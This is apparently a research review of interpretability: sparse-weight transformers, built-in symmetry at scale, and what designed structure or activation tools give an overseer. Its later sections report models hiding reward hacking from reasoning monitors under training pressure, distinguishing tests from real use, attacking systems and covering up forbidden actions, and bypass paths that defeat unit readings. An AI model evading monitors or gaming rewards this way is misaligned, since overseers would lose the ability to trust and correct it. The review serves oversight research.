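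They did find a meaningful division in a sparse model. Removing the components that appeared only in the circuits for multi-rule proofs made the model worse at those proofs but left it about as good at single-rule proofs. In the GPT-2-sized model that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch, removing the supposed circuit barely harmed performance, or even improved it, on two of four tasks. That model was only about 68% sparse and had no limit on its activations, so these results are weak evidence about the much sparser OpenAI models. They do suggest that setting some weights to zero isn't enough to make a network's circuits easy to isolate.

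### One weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task that a person has chosen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this by starting from a single weight and asking when it matters across the whole range of text that the model was trained on. Their method works as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
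2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs (the *recovery*).
4. Restore the weight only where the rule does *not* apply, and measure the repair again (the *inverse*).

The rule's score is the smaller of two numbers:

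score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, an inverse of 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always".

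The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably on average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Weights held at zero | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | about 99% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | about 98% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
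| Dense model from the replication | none | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | none | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from the replication share an architecture and training text, so they are the closest to a controlled comparison. The share of interpretable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The exact percentages are less reliable, because they changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

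The share of weights that pass can also be misleading when one network has many more weights than the other. For every 1,000 possible weights, the sparse model has about 20 that are nonzero, and about two of those pass. The dense model has 1,000, and 15 pass. The dense model has more weights with a reliable description, but it also has 985 without one, compared with about 18 in the sparse model. Most of the reduction in what a reader has to explain comes from the zeros, which the design guarantees. The sparse model's remaining weights also pass more often than the dense model's, but this improvement is smaller, and at least 85% of them still have no reliable description.

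Some of those weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express. The rules are based on words near the current one, so they can't easily describe a condition like being inside an unfinished string. Even a weight that passes isn't fully explained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They examined one neuron in OpenAI's model that seemed simply to detect numbers, and found that its nine input weights separately responded to things like one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" was correct but missed most of that detail.

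### Sparse activations as a test case

Korznikov and colleagues' October 2026 model of children's stories scored well for readable neurons, but it limits the number of active neurons rather than connections. This is a different structural prior, so the model's success isn't evidence for sparse weights.

It does produce small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. It kept about 95% of that probability with only 11 MLP neurons left on, and turning off just those 11 reduced the probability to about a fifth. The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer kept 95% of the probability, and the median circuit had 12. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits cover a whole task. The search again favours whatever set of neurons gives the right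 answer. In the first example, the researchers also reversed the activation of a neuron that seemed to represent hunger. "Eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely, as the neuron's label would suggest.

Korznikov and colleagues present the model mainly as a way to test other interpretability tools. The true features of an ordinary network are unknown, so nobody can check whether a tool has found them. In their model, each MLP output is the sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared what each learned with the known vectors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder 0.47, even though the layer met the autoencoder's assumptions exactly.

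## Built-in symmetry and the effect of scale on architectural differences

The largest weight-sparse transformers are still small, so nobody knows whether their structure would hold up in a much bigger model. Researchers know more about built-in symmetry because several groups have measured how its benefits change as training scales up. However, designers introduced it to improve accuracy and reduce the data needed for training, not to make networks interpretable.

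### Equivariance

Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule, and the force on one atom is (1, 0, 0). If someone turns the molecule by 90 degrees about the z-axis, the correct force becomes (0, 1, 0). A network is *equivariant* if its predictions always turn with the molecule:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the molecule and g is the rotation. The molecule's energy is a single number and should stay the same under rotation, a special case called invariance.

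Designers can make equivariance a hard constraint by using only operations that preserve it, such as adding vectors or measuring the angles between them. They can instead train an ordinary network with *data augmentation*, which randomly rotates each training example and its correct answer together. The network then has to learn the symmetry and may do so only approximately.

### An advantage that stayed about the same

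Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. The task was to predict how three to ten solid objects move as they fall and collide. The researchers trained both designs with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and fitted the lowest loss L that a compute budget C could buy:

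ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer's loss was lower by about a factor of two at every compute budget. If the two fitted curves are exact, that factor falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty intervals of the exponents overlap, so it's unclear whether the advantage declines slowly or stays constant. The budgets also count theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant design used the hardware less efficiently.

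In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute and varied the amount of data. The ordinary transformer fell much further behind the equivariant one when data were scarce. Data augmentation closed this gap when training repeated each example thousands of times. When the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept its lead.

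### An advantage that grew

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the benefit of built-in symmetry increases with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies and forces of molecular structures, using a set of 34 million structures.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Compute exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute |
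|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Features that rotate and capture finer angular detail | 0.403 | 60% |

The ratio between the losses of the first and last networks grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in compute. The pattern also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of training, which removes one doubt about the earlier study.

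Encouraging symmetry through training, instead of building it into the network, didn't have the same effect. Adding a loss term for the basic network's errors on five rotated copies of each molecule left the compute exponent unchanged, and each training step took six times as much compute. In runs that made 100 passes over 1% of the data, data augmentation prevented overfitting, but the exponent was still about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing.

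Symmetry probably isn't responsible for the whole trend, because the four networks differ in other ways too. Raising the angular detail in eSEN improved its exponent without changing its symmetry, so some of the benefit must come from richer geometric features. The networks were also small enough to train on a single GPU.

### Learning rotation from data

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, are more optimistic about leaving symmetry out. They estimate how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry from examples, if predictions change noticeably over distances of about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre is 0.1 ångström):

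| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Translation within a small repeating crystal cell | About 1 million |
| Swapping the labels of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation comes from dividing the surface of a sphere 4 ångströms in radius into patches 0.1 ångström wide: 4π · 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000. Large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so they can reach this number, but they will never reach the number for swapping atoms. Current practice fits these estimates, since nearly all such networks build in symmetry under translation and swapping, while several recent ones leave out rotation.

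Bigi and colleagues trained PET, a transformer with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. It had an F1 score of 0.924 on a benchmark for finding stable crystals, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. PET needed more passes through the data than published equivariant models, but each pass took less compute.

This doesn't directly contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, whose network without symmetry was much simpler and was mostly trained on each molecule only once. Bigi and colleagues compared finished models that differed in several ways. Their result shows that a network without the constraint can catch up, but the constraint could still give an advantage for the same compute.

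The symmetry that PET learns is also only approximate. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), the typical error from imperfect symmetry was 10% of the model's total error for energies and 31% for forces. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models. Most of those with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1 on that symmetry, while the PET models scored close to 0. The score falls exponentially as the deviation from symmetry grows, and a deviation of ten times the tolerance gives 0.00005, so a model can score almost 0 and still make useful predictions.

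Small deviations from symmetry can still matter in a simulation. No net force acts on titanium atoms in an unstable cubic arrangement, so an exactly symmetric model leaves them in place. PET's slight asymmetries pushed them into a different arrangement.

### Architectures that converge

In other fields, differences between architectures shrink with more training. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested how well the activations of more than 600 image models predict recordings from human and monkey brains. With little training data, the architectures differed clearly. CORnet-S, a network inspired by the visual system, predicted the recordings well after minimal training, while vision transformers did worse. With more data, the gaps narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S.

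Although the architectures had similar scores, a small vision transformer usually improved more than two convolutional networks did when Gokce and colleagues trained the models further on brain recordings.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that replace some of their attention with more efficient versions. For models with 480 million parameters, the fitted loss curves of the designs nearly coincide at every amount of training data. On long texts, the designs differ widely after little training, but the gaps shrink as training continues.

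### Symbolic mechanisms without the transformer

The studies of convergence mostly compare outputs or overall predictive power. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a particular internal mechanism. They trained networks to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. With words in place of those tokens, an example is "dog cat cat, sun moon", where the answer is "moon" because the first group follows the rule ABB. If the first group were "dog cat dog", which follows ABA, the answer would be "sun".

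Transformers learned to represent the third word's role, A or B, independently of the word itself. To test whether this representation affected the network's answer, Li and Webb subtracted the average activation for one role and added the average for the other. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer for the opposite rule.

They also removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for this kind of abstraction.

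| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| Identical queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Attention scores from a small network instead of a scalar product | About 90% |
| Plain MLP without attention | 100% |

The training data made a much larger difference. The flip rate rose from almost zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. It was also zero with a 50-word vocabulary when the network first became accurate, and close to 100% with 500 or more words. Architecture mainly affected speed. The plain MLP needed about 40,000 training steps and the transformer about 20,000.

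This is good evidence that a network doesn't need the transformer's special features to represent the rule in a way that works for any word. It is weaker evidence that the networks use the same mechanism. A plain MLP has no separate activations for each word, so Li and Webb had to change its whole hidden state, and they don't know how it carries out the task. The networks were also small, and even the transformers reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier researchers found in large language models.

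### Designs matched to datasets

Data does not seem to matter so much more than architecture on every task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted a transformer's design to a dataset by replacing its fixed activation functions with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on one task, froze them, and trained new networks with them from scratch. On some simple algorithmic tasks, such as addition, the new networks learned two to three times faster, but the benefit rarely carried over to other tasks. On language and computer code, the gains were small but carried over more easily.

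The group's follow-up, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), covers more than 6,000 language models with 40 to 120 million parameters. Tuned curves helped on all seven datasets. Curves tuned for mathematics worked poorly on ordinary text, while those tuned for ordinary text were about as good as the standard functions on mathematics. Curves tuned on scrambled text also worked poorly, so the useful ones must reflect token order and not just token frequency. The gains persisted with deeper models and more training on a subset of the mathematics questions, but Teney and colleagues don't know whether much larger language models would benefit too.

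### When data can replace a design choice

A built-in constraint can stay useful when other design choices stop being useful. For example, the curve y = x² + wx is symmetric about zero only if w is 0. One designer might fix w at 0, while another lets the model estimate it from n noisy examples, with a typical error of 1/√n.

| Examples | Error in w if learned | Error if fixed at 0, true w = 0 | Error if fixed at 0, true w = 0.1 |
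|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the symmetry is exact, fixing w rules out no correct answer, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, however much data there is. If the symmetry is only approximate, the fixed model is better with 25 examples and worse with 10,000. If the model can learn the symmetry from data, the advantage of building it in eventually becomes too small to matter.

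Rotational symmetry is exact for molecules, so a network with it built in never has to unlearn it. The design of CORnet-S is more like a good initial assumption about vision, and other networks can do without it if they train on enough images. A soft bias can also disappear because the task doesn't need it, as the curvature did in hyperbolic vision-language models.

Whether architectures appear to differ at scale also depends on the measure. In the physics task, the loss can keep falling towards zero, so a twofold advantage stays visible at any scale. Scores for predicting brain activity plateau, so architectures score similarly near the ceiling, which could hide remaining differences.

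None of this explains why the advantage grew in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments. A network without built-in symmetry may have to relearn each finer detail in many orientations, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotation accounts for only three of the problem's dimensions, and the problem has about three dimensions per atom. They call for a theory that would explain such a large change in the exponent.

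### Why lasting accuracy doesn't show lasting meaning

Equivariance determines how a network's features turn, but not what they stand for. Suppose two hidden vectors, u and v, represent the pull of a bond and the tilt of a ring. Another network could store u + v and u − v instead. For any rotation R,

R(u + v) = Ru + Rv

so the mixed vectors turn just as correctly, and the next layer can separate them again. Both networks could have the same symmetry and the same accuracy, but the second would be harder to read.

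*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a toy model whose true equivariant features were known. When there were more features than dimensions, superposition occurred despite the symmetry. Networks that learn symmetry from data are even less constrained. Domina and colleagues note that training pushes only these networks' outputs towards the symmetry, while their hidden layers can mix features that rotate in different ways.

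Similar internal representations don't settle the question either. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, some equivariant and some not. More accurate models had more similar representations of materials, and training data seemed to influence the representations more than architecture did. But the comparison mainly measures which inputs a model represents similarly, so it reveals little about what any single unit means.

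Li and Webb provide the clearest example of networks with equal accuracy but different internals. In one experiment, they varied how many words appeared in only one role during training, so that a network could learn which words go with which role instead of the rule. Accuracy on test examples similar to the training examples stayed near 100%, but the flip rate fell from 98% when no words were restricted to almost zero when all of them were. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks' answers differed only when the researchers swapped the words' roles, and the networks trained on fully restricted words failed.

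## What designed structure can and cannot give an overseer

An overseer can't tell from a model's accuracy how it reaches its answers, so they need some way to look inside it. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and an overseer wants to know whether an applicant's gender affects the recommendations. The designers gave the model a unit labelled "gender". Reading that unit will answer the question only if several other things are true.

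### From a labelled unit to a conclusion

The overseer is relying on these premises:

1. After training, the unit still represents gender and little else.
2. Later layers use the unit when they produce a recommendation.
3. No bypass path carries much information about gender to the recommendation.
4. All of this stays true after further training.
5. It also stays true for applications unlike the ones in the tests.

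If the unit is active, still represents gender and affects the output, then the model is using gender, even if there are bypass paths. But if the unit is inactive, the overseer can conclude that gender played no part only if there are no bypass paths. Overseers usually want to rule something out, so bypass paths are a serious problem for them.

The table gives an invented example in which gender affects 10% of recommendations. The first two columns show how often the unit is active when gender matters and when it doesn't. The other two show the chance that gender mattered given what the overseer reads, calculated with Bayes' rule.

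| Active when gender matters | Active when it doesn't | Chance gender mattered if the unit is active | Chance if it is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, gender bypasses the unit half the time, so an inactive unit lowers the estimated chance that gender mattered only from 10% to 5.5%. In the third row, the unit often responds to mentions of gender that make no difference to the recommendation. Many of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts may work this way, since nearly all describe what a text is about. In the last row, the unit's activity is unrelated to whether gender mattered, so reading it is useless.

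A hard constraint can close some bypass paths. In a strict concept bottleneck, for example, all the information used for a prediction passes through the concept layer. But another unit in that layer can still encode gender, just as the "has wings" unit encoded the bird's species. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because nobody can test them all, and some pruned circuits that matched the full model stopped matching it when the prompts changed.

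Someone who only wants to edit the model can assume less. Gao and colleagues use a definition of intrinsic interpretability that requires only that edits work. It therefore also covers designs with side channels, which they say give up some "structural fidelity" for more capability. An edit can work in such a model even if the unedited model never relied on the unit being edited. Adding a vector to an ordinary transformer's residual stream also changes its output.

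### The argument for building structure in

Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, argues that tools for analysing finished models assume an internal organization that training never enforced. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he writes that an ordinary model may represent the same concept in several ways, and that the tools can't identify which of them matters.

He supports this with an experiment on feature attribution methods, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. When the last layer of an image classifier was replaced with random weights, the 15 methods tested still produced plausible explanations, although the classifier no longer worked. He also cites a study in which sparse autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on tests of interpretability and causal editing. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points also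 find different features in the same model.

These are serious problems for those tools, and they show why any explanation needs a random baseline. But built-in structure can fail the same kind of test. One label-free concept bottleneck performed as well with shuffled concepts as with the correct ones. Adebayo calls Steerling-8B "fully transparent by design", but his argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because the model's residual can carry any information the concepts miss.

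He also reports that suppressing concepts in Steerling reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. This is useful evidence that people can control the model through its concepts, but weaker evidence that they can rule out a behavior this way, since more than a quarter of outputs were still harmful.

The better argument for built-in structure is that the designer has to commit to a claim before training, whereas a researcher who analyses a finished model can keep searching until some neuron or direction seems to fit. If a designer reserves a unit for gender, for example, other people can test whether gender is represented there and may find that it isn't. Researchers tested claims about capsule networks in this way and found them wrong.

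### The argument for analysing finished models

Analysis works on the models that people already use, and it can find things, including problems, that a concept list like Steerling's can't cover because nobody anticipated them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that doesn't need a list. It consists of two copies of the model under study, which they train as follows:

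1. The first copy receives an activation vector from the residual stream and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's activations suggested that it was treating a conversation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. This matters for the premise about unfamiliar inputs, because a model that distinguishes tests from real use may also behave differently in the two. AI agents using the tool also did better than agents using other tools at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

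The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. In principle, the two copies could hide information in their choice of words, much as a concept score can leak information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked the cases from the audit with independent methods. Because the descriptions could be unfaithful, they are better used as leads to investigate than as findings.

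Simpler tools also work to some extent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) uses the neurons of open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

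Cammarata thinks ordinary networks are already readable. He trained his improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size, though the smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Even if he is right, an overseer needs more than readable neurons, because a perfectly clear gender neuron can be inactive while a dozen others carry gender information to the output.

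Companies on both sides have a commercial interest, since Guide Labs is promoting Steerling and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

For someone overseeing a frontier model today, analysis is the more useful approach, mainly because they can apply it to that model. Built-in structure would be more useful if a developer knew in advance which information mattered and could close the bypass paths without losing much capability, but Steerling's designers couldn't do this.

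### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how those components interact. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, monitoring for misaligned behaviour that isn't mentioned in a model's output, and more basic research.

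One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators need to know what led Claude and other AI models to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

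Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this translation, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That judgement concerns tools for finished models, so it isn't evidence that built-in structure would be more reliable, but it does suggest how much evidence an overseer should ask for. Anthropic has used its tools in real investigations of its own frontier models and still wants to rely on other safeguards first, whereas most designed structures have only been tested in small models, on tasks their designers chose.

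### Penalizing what people read

A readable part of a model becomes less trustworthy if training rewards the model for how that part looks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google came across by accident, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could lower the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

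Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

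If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned hacks fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61% improvement even though the model was cheating more often.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was now hidden from the grader, the frequency of hacking terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from only one small pair of runs. Google cites the accident as an example of why it avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

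### How far this carries over to architecture

Written reasoning is text that a model produces, whereas a designed unit is part of the network. But a model can bypass many designed structures, just as the model in Google's run could cheat without writing about it.

A small example shows why this matters. Let c be the reading of a "gender" unit and b the contribution of a bypass path, so that the network's output is c + b. The output that fits the training data is 2. A developer who wants the model to stop using gender adds a penalty on the reading, and training minimizes

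(2 − c − b)² + c²

| Situation | Reading c | Bypass b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalty, bypass path open | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty, bypass path closed | 1 | none | 1 |
| Penalty, bypass path closed, next weight free to grow | close to 0 | none | close to 2 |

The reading falls to zero when the bypass path is open, even though the model uses gender as much as before. Closing the path reduces the model's use of gender, and the reading still matches that use. In the last row, the next layer multiplies c by a weight that training can increase, so the network can shrink the reading and compensate with a larger weight. Forcing the unit to be either 0 or 1 would prevent this, but the network might then encode gender in other units.

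This can happen without anything like an intention to hide. Hyperbolic models reduced their entailment penalty by flattening the space instead of learning a hierarchy. Shone and Dunlap found a related problem with unlearning, where most methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge rather than remove it.

The comparison is limited because ordinary training on concept labels creates little pressure to hide anything. The risk would be greater if a developer saw an unwelcome concept, such as deception, and trained the model to reduce that concept's activation. This could be riskier than penalizing text, because gradient descent can directly adjust every weight that contributes to the activation. Nobody seems to have tested this by penalizing a designed unit and measuring how much of its information moves elsewhere in the network.

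Developers can also use readings without training on them, for example by rejecting a model that fails a check. But if they keep retraining until some version passes, they are still selecting for clean readings, though more slowly than if they trained on them.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

There is little direct evidence on whether designed structure survives later training. Steerling is the clearest case, because Guide Labs took the same measurements before and after teaching it to follow instructions. Its concept contribution held up, but its labelled and discovered concepts overlapped much more afterward.

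Guide Labs kept most of its interpretability losses on during that stage, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a customer fine-tuned the model on ordinary text with no concept labels. That fine-tuning would change the hidden states that the labelled concepts depend on, and no loss would keep those concepts accurate. The weights and code are public, so outside researchers could test this with fairly little compute.

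Removable experts also provide some evidence, since the effect of REX's deletions outlasted instruction training. But that training included no life-science material, so the models had little opportunity to relearn biology. For reinforcement learning, the closest evidence comes from work that used gradient routing to confine reward hacking to removable neurons. This work shows that developers can add structure during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that structure from pretraining lasts through it.

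Shone and Dunlap compared ordinary neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. If designed units behave the same way, their labels might survive a short fine-tune. Neurons can change more over longer training. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy". It eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair, so a label written early in training would have been wrong by the end.

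Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of another model, the teacher, but doesn't directly train it to copy the teacher's internal structure. For example, an ordinary MLP trained to imitate an MLP with sparse activations mixed many of the original's neurons together. A student with the same design as its teacher might preserve the structure better, but its developer would have to measure that separately.

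### What a developer could publish

A developer who claims a model has readable structure could support the claim with a few measurements. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety, so a report of these measurements should make gaps in the evidence easy to see.

The developer should first report how much the model uses the structure. For the gender unit, the developer would replace its activation with one from another applicant and count how many recommendations change. Each named part needs a separate figure, which Steerling's combined contribution score doesn't provide.

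The *bypass share* is the proportion of an effect that remains when the designed structure can't carry it. To measure it, the developer could take 1,000 applications, change only the applicant's gender, and count the changed recommendations. Suppose there are 80. The developer then repeats the test with the gender unit held at its original value. If 60 recommendations still change,

bypass share = 60 / 80 = 75%

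An overseer should then put little trust in an inactive gender unit. In a model like Steerling, the software must also stop the residual from cancelling the change, or the bypass share would be 100% regardless of what the model had learned. Freezing a unit can produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training, so the developer should try more than one way of freezing it.

Matched controls come next, along with a shuffled-label version if the structure has named parts. If full-size controls are too expensive, a series of smaller ones would still help, provided the developer states how much larger the final model is than the largest control.

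Finally, the developer should measure use and bypass again after every training stage, and on the exact version that people will use. The report should also state whether any training loss, or any choice between versions of the model, depended on the readings. If so, the developer needs a separate test that was not used to train the model or to choose between versions.

Some useful tests won't exist when a model comes out. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Developers could prepare for this by giving outside researchers continued access to old checkpoints, including those saved before each stage of later training.
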